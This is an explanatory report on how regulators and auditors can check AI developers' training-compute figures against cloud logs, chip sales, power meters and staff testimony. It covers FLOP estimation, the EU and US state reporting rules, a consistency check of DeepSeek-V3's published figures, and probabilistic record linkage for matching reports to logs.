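# Verifying AI Developers' Compute and Training-Run Reports Against Independent Records When Records May Be Altered

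## What developers report and who else keeps records

Verifying a compute report means comparing an AI developer's statement about its computation with records of the same activity that someone else keeps. Verification matters because several laws now use the amount of computation behind a model to decide which developers carry extra duties, and the developer usually calculates that amount itself. A large training run (one continuous or resumed computation that sets or changes a model's parameters) also leaves traces with cloud companies, chip suppliers and electricity utilities, and in the chips' own sensors. A verifier, meaning a regulator, an auditor or another state, can check the developer's statement against these traces. However, the traces are noisy, their keepers collected them for other purposes, and someone with access may have altered them.

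In a hypothetical case, a developer tells a regulator that it trained a model on 30,000 rented AI chips over 90 days, using 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps counted to measure training compute). The cloud company's closest usage log entry for that customer shows 31,000 chips over 95 days. The two records probably describe the same run, but the log shows about 9% more chip time. That difference matters because three US states set a legal threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The developer's figure is just below it, while converting the log's chip time to FLOP at the same rate gives a figure just above it. The cloud company may have counted spare chips and a few days of setup, or the developer may have left out work that its engineers had to repeat after a hardware failure. It is also possible that someone deliberately understated the figure, or that the extra chip time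 went into a smaller, unreported run. The verifier has to say which explanation is right, using two documents that weren't written to be compared.

### How chip time becomes FLOP

Cloud companies usually bill in chip-hours, one chip-hour being one AI chip in use for one hour. Laws count FLOP. A formula connects the two:

FLOP = chips × peak rate × seconds × MFU

A chip's peak rate is the number of operations per second that its manufacturer specifies under ideal conditions. Large training runs fall well short of this rate because chips spend time waiting for data, memory and each other. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the share of the peak rate used for operations the model needs.

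In the invented case, suppose the chip has a peak rate of 10^15 operations per second and MFU is 40%. Thirty thousand chips running for 90 days (7.776 million seconds) could perform at most 2.33 × 10^26 operations, and 40% of that is the developer's figure of 9.3 × 10^25. The developer's run comes to 64.8 million chip-hours, while the log's entry comes to 70.7 million, or 1.02 × 10^26 operations at the same MFU.

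Lowering the MFU for the log from 40% to 36.7% removes the disagreement, because the log then also gives 9.3 × 10^25. Both percentages could be correct, with 40% covering the productive days and 36.7% the whole rental. The cloud company can count chips and hours, but MFU depends on the customer's model and software, so the figure needed to resolve the disagreement comes from the party under scrutiny. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US research institute RAND that has not yet been peer reviewed, lists as an open research problem how to estimate the best MFU that a given workload could reach on a given cluster of chips, and the power draw that should go with it.

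Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) is calculated like MFU but also counts repeated operations. Training software often saves memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them later. The forward pass, in which the model processes its data, accounts for about a third of each training step's necessary arithmetic, so repeating all of it makes HFU about a third higher than MFU. With that repetition, the run at 40% MFU would have an HFU of about 53%, and its total would rise from 9.3 × 10^25 to 1.24 × 10^26 FLOP. This difference is one reason disputes over what counts as training compute matter in practice.

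A developer can also calculate a FLOP figure without mentioning chips. Training a standard language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 9.3 × 10^25 operations. *Training compute thresholds*, an external scientific study for the EU, presents both the hardware-based and parameter-based methods and discusses the difficulty of estimating compute for complex architectures.

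The two methods often don't provide independent checks on each other, because developers normally calculate MFU by dividing the parameter-based count by the chips' theoretical maximum. Using that MFU in the hardware formula simply reproduces the parameter-based count, even if that count is wrong. Agreement between the methods provides some evidence only if the chip-hours come from someone other than the developer and outside evidence supports the MFU.

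### What the law makes developers report

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a duty to report compute. It puts heavier duties on general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Act presumes a model has the capabilities that put it in this class once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Under the consolidated text of July 2026, on the Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition or after it becomes known that the model will. The notice must include the information needed to show that the condition has been or will be met. The deadline is early because developers plan large runs well ahead and allocate the compute up front, according to the Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces on its *Recital 112* page.

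Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) have an annex on estimating training compute. Developers may track their chip use or calculate from the model's architecture, and the estimate must be accurate to within 30%, according to *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a report by the trade news site PPC Land. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The 30% tolerance is wide enough that a developer could exceed the notification threshold while estimating in good faith that it had not. A developer that estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and so sends no notice, could have used 1.17 × 10^25. The 9% gap in the invented case would fall well within the tolerance.

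Article 52 requires only the developer to report to the Commission. If the Commission "becomes aware" that a developer failed to notify it of a model, it may designate the model by its own decision. The Act's scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a model. Neither power requires cloud companies or chip suppliers to tell the Commission about unreported models.

In the United States, no single federal law aimed specifically at frontier AI developers governs these disclosures, the news outlet CNA reported in September 2026. State laws cover some of them. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law does not require the developer to report the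 total.

A California developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a transparency report giving its website, a contact channel, the release date, and the model's languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and large developers also send it regular summaries of risk from internal use of their models. The California State Assembly analysis of the bill noted that it sets no particular standards for the disclosures. The Act uses compute only to define which developers it covers. A developer that puts its largest model's training compute at 9.3 × 10^25 operations falls below the threshold and has nothing to file under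 the Act, so a verifier has no report to check. The Act's ban on false statements doesn't obviously cover a wrong compute figure either, since it concerns catastrophic risk and the developer's own safety framework.

California's legislature seems to have recognized part of the problem. By January 2027 and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether parties other than the developer could verify which developers the definitions cover.

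New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows the same pattern and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that bring it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two laws' frameworks and transparency reports as identical. The text from the New York State Senate has the same 10^26 definition as California's law and a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. It also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement every two years with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, covering names, addresses, major owners and contact people. The statement doesn't include a compute figure, and third parties have no duty to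 supply records. The office may consider additional reporting requirements that serve safety and transparency, so New York could apparently require compute reports by regulation alone.

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require an independent audit, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also uses the 10^26 threshold. From January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement, much like New York's, with the state's emergency management agency. Each year from January 2028, they must also hire a third party with no financial interest in them to audit their compliance with the rules on safety frameworks and transparency reports. The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit.

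This is the closest any of the three states comes to an outside check, but it is a weak check on compute. The audited rules don't require developers to state a compute figure. An auditor who wanted to know whether a model had crossed 10^26 could argue that usage records were reasonably necessary. But the Act gives the auditor no right to a cloud company's files, so the auditor would most likely be reading the developer's own copies, and the developer may restrict note-taking and copying.

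Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP today, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, which cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump rescinded in January 2025, called for a second record of some training runs. It directed the US government to have cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report when one of them trained a highly capable model. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) used the order as a case study and argued for extending record keeping and validation to domestic customers, whom this part of the order did not cover.

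### Who else holds a record

An independent record is a record of the reported activity kept by someone other than the developer. Candidate records measure different things, and several are independent only under certain arrangements.

| Record | Who keeps it | What it measures | Does it draw on the developer's own data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud usage and billing logs | Cloud provider | Customer account, chips, hours, charges | No, unless the developer owns the cloud |
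| Chip sales and inventories | Chip makers, resellers, data center operators | How many chips of which type went where | Sales records: no. Inventories: yes, where the developer does the counting |
| Electricity meters | Utility, or the data center operator | Energy use over time for a site or part of one | Utility meter: no. Internal meter: yes, if the developer runs the site |
| Telemetry (readings that chips and servers produce about their own operation) | Whoever operates the servers | Power draw, memory use and activity, chip by chip | Often yes |
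| Network logs | Data center operator, or a verifier with its own device | Data passing between chips | Yes, if the developer runs the network; less so with a verifier's device |
| Satellite images | Imaging companies, intelligence agencies | Buildings, construction, cooling and power equipment | No |
| Staff testimony | Employees, and the officials who take their statements | What people saw, did or heard | It comes from inside the company but not from its record systems |

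Heim and colleagues argue in detail that cloud providers can serve as record keepers. Providers already collect data on customers and workloads for billing, marketing, service analysis and legal compliance. At a minimum, they have billing information and can get basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues expect that providers could use this information to work out how much compute a customer used and for what type of workload, such as large-scale training or inference (running a finished model), without reading the customer's code. Providers would need access to the code to answer more detailed questions, such as which data went into the training or whether a particular safety test took place.

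Heim and colleagues write that the data "likely" make it possible to develop such techniques, but they name robustness against evasion as an unsolved part of classifying workloads. There are legal precedents in other industries. Airlines keep passenger records and check identities for the state, and banks do something similar under anti-money-laundering rules.

Ownership is a harder problem for the cloud log, because the most advanced AI research takes place at the largest cloud companies or with them. Heim and colleagues cite OpenAI's collaboration with Microsoft and Anthropic's ties to Amazon and Google, and note that Meta provides compute mainly to itself. When a company trains a model on its own chips in its own building, it also keeps the usage log, so the log can't independently confirm what the company reports. Heim and colleagues want record-keeping duties to cover in-house computing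 as well, so that no company can avoid them by labelling its use internal, but the company would still be keeping its own log.

Most of the other records are less direct evidence of the FLOP used in training. Chip sales records can put an upper limit on the compute available to a developer, but they don't show how the chips were used after delivery. A utility's meter is independent of the developer, but it also counts electricity used by cooling, idle servers and every other customer in the building. Telemetry is much more detailed, but the server operator usually runs the software that collects it.

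Baker and colleagues propose that verifiers collect their own records instead of relying on the developer's. Verifiers would install devices around the chips, either network taps that intercept the data passing between chips or sensors that record quantities such as power. Power readings from the developer's software and from a sensor the verifier has secured may match, but only the sensor reading is an independent record. A small trusted cluster would re-run parts of the declared work to see whether it reproduces, and the sensor readings would show whether the declared work adds up to the site's total. Baker and colleagues list six "largely independent" layers of verification: chip security features, network taps, sensors, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. They think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance alone. Many of the technologies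 don't exist yet or haven't been seriously tested, and Baker and colleagues expect the technical layers to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress. They treat satellite images as a weaker supplement.

Staff testimony is attractive mainly because it needs no new hardware. Baker and colleagues note that its value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The law also protects some witnesses better than others. California's SB 53 gives special protections to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules jobs on the cluster and knows the chip count may well fall outside that group and have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

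### Correctness, completeness and independence

Nuclear inspectors distinguish between whether a state's declaration is correct, meaning that what it declared is true, and whether it is complete, meaning that it left nothing out. Baker and colleagues divide the verification of AI in much the same way, into checking that declared uses of compute are as claimed and checking that there are no undeclared uses. The second check consists of accounting for all the use of known data centers and making sure that nobody has a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips.

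In the invented case, a good match between report and log would support the report's correctness. The leftover 5.9 million chip-hours raise a question about its completeness, even within a known data center. At 40% MFU, they amount to about 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, not far below the EU's threshold. If the developer also trained a model in a building the verifier doesn't know about, neither document would show it. Chip sales, electricity demand, satellite images or people who know about it might reveal it.

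Each of these comparisons depends on assumptions about how errors arise. A verifier compares a report with a log on several fields, such as chip count, start date, duration and chip-hours. Field independence is the assumption that, once we know whether the two records describe the same run, agreement on one field gives no information about agreement on another. This is false when one field is calculated from others. Chip-hours are chips multiplied by hours, so if a log includes spare chips that the report omits, the two records will differ on both chip count and chip-hours, and a verifier who treats these as two separate warnings counts the same cause twice.

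Source independence is the same kind of assumption, applied to whole records. It means that a run's absence from one record, or an error in that record, doesn't change the chance of absence or error in another. Suppose a billing log misses one run in ten, and so does a set of power readings. If the misses are independent, one run in a hundred is missing from both. But if whoever gathers the power readings took the list of buildings from the cloud company's files, a building missing from one record will also be missing from the other. In the worst case, both records miss the same runs, so the second adds nothing and one run in ten is still missing from both.

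An insider is a person or system with authorized access to a record who can change, delete or invent entries in it. Examples include a billing administrator at a cloud company, an engineer with write access to the telemetry database, and an automated agent with the same credentials. Honest mistakes in two companies' files are unlikely to match, but an insider who wants a false report to pass has a strong reason to make the false entries agree across fields and, with enough access, across records.

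## How far honest records of one training run disagree

The 9% gap in the invented case is small by the standards of published compute figures. *Training compute thresholds* compares parameter-based and hardware-based estimates for 23 models, using data from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks how much computation goes into AI. The two estimates for a model differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so a factor of two is not unusual. These models were fairly easy to estimate, because their developers had published the details that both calculations need.

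Lowering a true figure by a quarter would create a discrepancy of a factor of about 1.33, which is less than that average. A verifier can therefore learn little from the size of a gap without knowing its cause. Honest parties may count different things, measure the same thing differently, or have to guess a missing number.

### What counts as training compute

The Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of leading AI companies, set out one convention for counting compute in its 2024 *Issue Brief*. The European Commission set out another in its 2025 guidelines, for deciding which models exceed the EU's threshold.

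| Computation | Industry convention | EU convention |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculating results to save memory | Leave out | May leave out |
| Discarded versions and failed experiments | Leave out discarded versions | May leave out if only the lessons people learned carry over |
| Generating synthetic training data | No rule | Count, including rejected samples, unless the data is public |
| Training a teacher model | No rule | May leave out |
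| Training reward models and other helper models | No rule | May leave out |
| Separately trained models combined into one | Count all of them if joint training follows | Count all of them |
| Permitted inaccuracy | Approximations that change the total by less than 5% | 30% of the reported estimate |

In distillation, one model learns to imitate the outputs of another, usually larger, model called the teacher. A reward model scores another model's answers during training. In the last row, the 5% covers deliberate simplifications and the 30% covers error from any cause, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

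Synthetic data, meaning training data that a model produced, can make the biggest difference. Under the EU convention, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 should count the arithmetic for generating all 100. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. Suppose a model of the same size generates ten tokens for each one the developer keeps. Generation then takes 20 operations per parameter for every kept token, on top of the 6 for training. If a tenth of a run's training tokens come from this process, counting the generation raises the run's total by a third.

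The effect can be far larger. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017, learned by playing against itself. According to *Training compute thresholds*, it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to work out each move and only about 10^11 to train on it, so a count that left out the self-play would miss more than 99% of the computation. By contrast, preference tuning of the language model Tülu 405B (training on pairs of better and worse answers) took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, against 4 × 10^25 for the original training, so leaving it out would change the total by about 0.001%, too little for any plausible verifier to notice.

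*Training compute thresholds* recommends counting AlphaGo Zero's self-play toward training compute, because the moves depended on the system's state at the time and would have been much less useful for training another system. It recommends leaving out synthetic data that other developers could reuse, partly because auditors would struggle to tell which model had produced a dataset. It acknowledges that the AI Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the things to count, and the Commission's guidelines followed suit.

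Even a fairly detailed rule can produce different compute totals for the same work. The European Commission lets developers leave out failed synthetic-data experiments whose results they discard. If a developer generates 100 samples and discards them all as a failed experiment, it counts none of the compute, but if it keeps 10, it counts the compute for all 100. A cloud provider's log would probably look the same in both cases.

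Industry's case for leaving some compute out of the reported total is strongest for recomputation. The Frontier Model Forum points out that these extra operations only make up for a shortage of memory and don't make the model more capable. If two developers trained identical models on chips with different amounts of memory, it would be odd for only one of them to cross a legal threshold. The Forum also argues for leaving out discarded branches, because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. *Training compute thresholds* agrees, comparing such experiments to the earlier research that every new model draws on.

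The industry's objection to counting synthetic data is more practical. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the Commission to drop the requirement. It argued that developers rarely include a whole synthetic dataset in the final training data, and that they can't feasibly isolate the compute used to generate the portions they do include. The Commission kept the requirement. Its rule on rejected samples partly avoids the problem, because a developer that counts all the compute used for generation doesn't have to work out which samples ended up in the training data.

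Critics of exclusions worry that developers will use them to hide substantial parts of their work from regulators. A developer could train an expensive teacher model that it never releases, distill it into a smaller model, and report only the smaller model's training. A branch can count as discarded even though the developer used its results to decide how to train the next one. In Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu describe the final training run as the last step after experiments, synthetic data generation and models that companies never release. If final runs are less than half of the total, a log of all of a company's research and development would show more than twice the compute of its final runs, even if both records were honest.

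Excluding recomputation seems right for deciding which models cross a threshold. But every exclusion complicates verification, because a cloud provider's log still includes the excluded compute. Developers could fix much of this by listing that compute on a separate line. The Commission expects them to document their assumptions and the uncertainty in their estimates, but it doesn't ask for an itemized list of what they left out.

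### The same run measured in different ways

A developer's chips may carry out many more operations than the 10^25 FLOP it correctly declares under either convention. Full recomputation adds about a third, bringing the hardware total to about 1.33 × 10^25. If evaluations and abandoned branches on the same chips add another eighth to that, the total reaches 1.5 × 10^25. Recomputation adds much less than a third if the developer repeats only the parts of the forward pass that take less compute, so a verifier has to know which approach the developer chose. Baker and colleagues treat duplicated operations as a separate problem and outline ways to account for them.

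Hardware failures probably explain little of the disagreement between honest records. A chip failed about every three hours while Meta was training Llama 3, but *Training compute thresholds* cites an estimate that this lowered utilization by only 1%. Repeated work after failures is therefore unlikely to explain the 9% gap in the invented case, unless the run went unusually badly.

Utilization causes much more disagreement. Language model training typically achieves an MFU between 20% and 60%, according to the same study. The same chip-hours can therefore produce three times as much useful arithmetic in one run as in another.

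The range is even wider when a cluster does work other than standard training. A chip generating text for a single user reads every parameter from memory and does only about two operations with each. An Nvidia H100 can read roughly 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second. At two bytes per parameter, that allows about 3.35 × 10^12 operations per second, or 0.3% of the chip's peak rate of about 10^15. Generating text for many users at once raises the percentage a lot, because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. Newer training methods include long stretches of text generation, so a single MFU for the whole run may average over phases with very different MFUs.

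The Frontier Model Forum describes a hardware-based method that multiplies chip-days by the chip's peak operations, without a utilization factor. The Forum considers this less precise than counting from the model's architecture, and suggests that firms might use it for initial assessments. The method overstates the useful arithmetic by a factor of 5 at an MFU of 20%, and about 1.7 at 60%. For the invented developer, the method gives a figure well above the US states' threshold instead of just below it.

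The word "utilization" is also ambiguous. Common monitoring software reports the share of time a chip is running anything at all, which can be close to 100% when MFU is 40%. Someone who put the monitoring figure into the formula would make an honest error of a factor of 2.5.

Number formats can add another factor of two to the disagreement. Chips work faster on less precise numbers, and an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one. Both conventions count every operation equally, whatever its format. But a verifier who estimates operations from chip-hours has to choose a peak rate, which depends on the format, and many runs mix formats. *Training compute thresholds* recommends assuming the smallest format when different jobs share the same chips, but notes that this may overstate the total.

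One of the European Commission's worked examples depends heavily on an assumed utilization. The annex to its guidelines estimates the compute used to train an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters, which took 370,000 hours of H100 time. Assuming 50% utilization, the Commission arrives at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. By the parameter formula, that total would require about 108 trillion training tokens, three times as many as any other model in the annex. With 36 trillion tokens, the annex's highest figure for another model, the implied utilization is about 16%. Either the Commission's estimate is several times too high, or the model had an extraordinary amount of training data. This model is far below any threshold for systemic risk, so the discrepancy doesn't affect its classification, but the same assumption could easily determine the classification of a model near 10^25 FLOP.

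*Training compute thresholds* suggests that a regulator could infer hardware hours from energy use, then compare the compute estimate with the developer's. This works only if the regulator knows how much of the electricity went to the chips. Suppose the chips in the invented case draw 700 watts each and the meter shows 63.5 gigawatt-hours for the whole rental. If cooling, networking and other equipment add 40% to the chips' consumption, the reading fits the developer's 30,000 chips over 90 days. If they add 28%, it fits the cloud log's 31,000 chips over 95 days. The total alone can't settle whether the chips ran for the extra five days, but daily readings would help.

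Estimating operations from energy use is harder still. Moving data uses power without adding to the FLOP count, and idle chips draw some power too. The energy needed for an operation also depends on the number format. The same study cites figures for BitNet, a design that simplifies a model's arithmetic, in which a multiplication and an addition together take 0.20 picojoules instead of 7.66. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think even identifying the kind of work chips are doing from measurements such as power use is difficult if a well-resourced state is trying to deceive the verifier. They think it could be feasible, especially if the verifier gets temporary access to the code and so has correctly labeled examples to learn from.

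### A check on DeepSeek-V3's published figures

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024 by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, shows what a verifier can do when the developer publishes the relevant numbers. DeepSeek reported that the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and that pre-training (the first and by far the largest phase) used 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million chip-hours. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips but the same peak rate for the arithmetic used in training.

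The parameter formula gives the useful arithmetic:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The chip-hours come to 9.59 × 10^9 chip-seconds, so each chip performed about 3.4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The peak rate is about 9.9 × 10^14 in a 16-bit format and twice that in an 8-bit format. DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic in 8 bits and some in higher precision. The implied MFU is about 35% measured against the 16-bit peak and 17% against the 8-bit peak. Neither looks suspicious, since 35% is in the middle of the usual range and 17% is only slightly below it.

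This test can catch some large errors. If someone used all 671 billion parameters in the formula instead of the 37 billion active ones, the total would be 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the EU's threshold. The chips would have had to run at more than three times even their 8-bit peak, which is impossible. Likewise, if the chip-hours are right, the true total can't be ten times what the published figures imply.

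A smaller understatement could still pass. If the true total were three times the reported one, just under 10^25 FLOP, the chips would have needed to reach 52% of their 8-bit peak. That would be very impressive engineering, but the test can't rule it out. If the chip-hours are correct, the upper limit is about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, so this check alone doesn't prove that the model was below the EU threshold.

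The test also can't detect an omission that lowers the reported tokens and chip-hours in the same proportion. If a developer left out half of each, the implied MFU would not change. Leaving a separate run out of both figures would not affect it either. DeepSeek said that its cost figures excluded earlier research and experiments. Because all the inputs came from DeepSeek, the result shows only that its statements are consistent with each other.

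*Training compute thresholds* regards a mismatch of more than a factor of 10 between a developer's two estimates as evidence of non-compliance, but warns that ordinary differences of up to a factor of 2 make fraud hard to establish. It also suggests combining the estimates using their geometric mean (the square root of their product). If the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, each is within a factor of about 1.18 of the mean. This may be a sensible way to get one number for a legal threshold, but it doesn't make the number more trustworthy, because both estimates could be too low for the same reason.

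### When outsiders have to guess

According to *Training compute thresholds*, few developers report their training compute, and those that do often don't explain how they estimated it. The industry submission on the EU guidelines described a model's training compute as potentially "highly sensitive information" that developers would disclose to authorities but not to companies that modify their models.

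DeepSeek-V3 also illustrates how much precision an outsider loses. An analyst who knew only that DeepSeek had used 2,048 chips could assume that the run lasted two to four months, which *Training compute thresholds* gives as the usual length of a modern training run. With an MFU of 20% to 60% and the 16-bit peak rate, the analyst would estimate between 2.1 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The figure of 3.3 × 10^24 from DeepSeek's own disclosures falls towards the lower end of this range. But the top of the range is six times the bottom, and the EU's threshold lies within it, so the analyst could not tell the Commission whether DeepSeek had to notify it.

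Outside estimates can do better than this. Researchers at Epoch AI found in 2022 that the hardware-based and parameter-based methods typically agreed to within a factor of two, even when the researchers had to guess some of the inputs. But both estimates can miss the truth by much more than that if they leave out the same work. Epoch AI has since described how such omissions have become more likely. When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90–99% of a model's training compute. Developers now rely heavily on distillation, synthetic data, reward models and additional training for reasoning. These can all use significant compute, and existing rules often don't count them.

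A regulator could also estimate a model's training compute from its test performance, since models trained with more compute generally do better. *Training compute thresholds* lists this as a possible spot check for models whose developers claim they are clearly below the threshold. The check needs no confidential information, but a model distilled from a strong teacher may perform far better than its own training compute would suggest. A high score could therefore come from a hidden run or from a method that the EU convention lets the developer leave out.

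Public documents are unlikely to fill the gap as they stand. *From Claim to Check*, a 2026 audit by Chaudhury, examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers. Outsiders could directly verify 21% of the claims using only the information released with them. The main problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure and lack of access to the evaluation context. *From Claims to Compliance*, an audit by Mahule, covered 412 claims from evaluation reports and model cards (the summaries that developers publish with their models). It rated 38.1% as well supported and 20.1% as unsubstantiated, and safety claims had the weakest support. The two audits' percentages aren't directly comparable, because Chaudhury tested whether outsiders could validate claims, while Mahule rated how well the evidence supported them.

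Both audits mainly concerned claims about things like safety and performance, so they don't give a failure rate for compute figures, but ambiguous wording is just as much of a problem for those figures. If the invented developer published only "9.3 × 10^25 FLOP", a reader couldn't tell whether the figure included recomputation, synthetic data or the training of a teacher model, and so wouldn't know how large a total to expect in the cloud provider's log.

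## Matching reports to records statistically

A verifier has to establish that a developer's figure and a cloud provider's figure describe the same run before it can ask why they differ. This is often obvious with one report and one log entry, but it gets harder with dozens of reports and a log of thousands of jobs, especially if developers rent chips through subsidiaries or resellers, or if the provider removes customer names before handing over its log.

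Record linkage is a family of statistical methods for deciding which records in different files describe the same thing when the files share no reliable identifier. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2022), a review of these methods, traces the first computerized version to 1959, when Newcombe and colleagues matched 34,138 birth records from British Columbia to 114,471 marriage records. No single piece of information was entirely reliable, but by combining names, initials, birthplaces and other details, they found about 98.3% of the true matches, and about 0.7% of their links were wrong.

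No published study appears to have applied record linkage to training-run reports, so the evidence on how well it works comes from records about people. The closest policy proposals are about creating and checking the records. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that both cloud providers and developers report large-scale training compute, which would create the two files a verifier needs. Heim and colleagues suggest that developers could tell providers about their compute use, and that providers could check this against actual usage. If regulators also required the same run number on both records, matching honest records would take little statistical work.

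### From two files to candidate pairs

In a new hypothetical, a developer reports a training run on 16,000 chips for 90 days. That is 34.6 million chip-hours, or about 5 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% MFU on the chips from the earlier example. One entry in a cloud provider's log shows 16,400 chips of the same type in the same region, running for 92 days, or 36.2 million chip-hours, and starting a day earlier than the developer reported. The verifier holds 40 reports and wants to know whether this entry records the run in this report.

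The verifier first chooses fields that both files contain, which rules out FLOP. It uses chip-hours, start date, region and chip type, and leaves out chip count and duration because chip-hours already reflect them.

Comparing 40 reports with every job in a log of 10,000 would take 400,000 comparisons, almost all of them pointless. Statisticians usually reduce the number by blocking, which means comparing only records that agree on some basic fact, such as a postal code. The verifier here uses a cruder filter, dropping every log entry below a million chip-hours, which leaves 60 entries and 2,400 pairs to compare.

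Blocking can lose true matches. Dasylva, Goussanou and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the probabilistic method of record linkage*, studied two Canadian administrative files with 23.9 million people in common. Blocking on birth month and year, plus codes for family name and city, cut about 571 trillion possible pairs to 99 million but discarded 15.8% of the true matches. In the hypothetical, the size cutoff would lose any run that the provider had logged as many small jobs.

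Murray (2016), in *Probabilistic Record Linkage and Deduplication after Indexing, Blocking, and Filtering*, describes a less strict option, which is to keep any pair that agrees on at least one of several facts. A verifier could keep pairs that share a start month or a region, so that one wrong entry wouldn't rule out a true match. Murray also notes that the remaining pairs tend to look more alike than random pairs, even when they don't match. For example, many large customers will rent the same recent chip, so a shared chip type isn't much evidence.

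The verifier then compares each remaining pair, field by field. Honest parties can measure the same quantity differently, so chip-hours count as agreeing if they are within 10% of each other, and start dates if they are within three days. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (Sadinle, 2016) uses several levels of disagreement, from none to extreme, instead of a yes or no. With levels, a gap of 11% would count against a match much less than a gap of 60%.

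### Weighing agreement

Most later work builds on a model that the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969. It uses two probabilities for each field:

- m is the probability that the field agrees if the two records describe the same run.
- u is the probability that the field agrees if they describe different runs.

When a field agrees, the likelihood ratio is m/u, which is how many times more likely agreement is for a match than for a non-match. When a field disagrees, the ratio is (1 − m)/(1 − u). The linkage weight is the logarithm of the ratio. With base-2 logarithms, each extra point of weight doubles the odds of a match.

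The values below are invented for the hypothetical.

| Field | m | u | Ratio if it agrees | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 0.90 | 0.05 | 18 | +4.2 | −3.2 |
| Start date | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | +4.2 | −4.2 |
| Region | 0.98 | 0.20 | 4.9 | +2.3 | −5.3 |
| Chip type | 0.99 | 0.40 | 2.5 | +1.3 | −5.9 |

The model needs separate weights for agreement and disagreement on each field, such as chip type. Unrelated runs often use the same chip, so agreement is only weak evidence of a match. But both parties should know which chip the run used, so disagreement is strong evidence against a match.

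If the fields are independent, the verifier can multiply the ratios or, equivalently, add the weights. The report and the log entry agree on all four fields, so the combined ratio is 18 × 19 × 4.9 × 2.475, or about 4,150, and the total weight is about 12.

The probability that a pair matches depends on how rare matches are, as well as on the ratio of 4,150. Suppose 30 of the 2,400 pairs are true matches. Before the verifier compares any fields, the odds that a given pair matches are 30 to 2,370, or 1 to 79. Multiplying by 4,150 gives odds of about 52 to 1, so the probability of a match is about 98%.

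The model can also account for how common a value is. As Binette and Steorts explain, two records that share the name Xander are more likely to match than two that share the name John. If only 2% of log entries used an unusual chip, agreement on that chip would have a ratio of about 50 instead of 2.5.

### Deciding, and sending doubtful pairs to a person

Fellegi and Sunter's rule has two thresholds. The verifier links pairs whose weight is above the upper one, rejects pairs below the lower one, and sends those in between to a person. Two error rates determine the thresholds: the probability of linking a pair that doesn't match (μ) and the probability of rejecting a pair that does (λ). Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any chosen μ and λ, their rule leaves the fewest pairs undecided, as *Scaling Bayesian Probabilistic Record Linkage with Post-Hoc Blocking* (2019) recounts.

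In the hypothetical, a pair with no disagreements has a weight of about 12. One disagreement brings it down to between 3.5 and 4.8, and any two bring it below zero. If the verifier sets its thresholds at 10 and 0, it can expect these results:

| Comparison | True matches | Non-matches | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four fields agree | 24.9 | 0.5 | Link |
| One field disagrees | 4.8 | 20.6 | Send to a person |
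| Two or more disagree | 0.3 | 2,348.9 | Reject |

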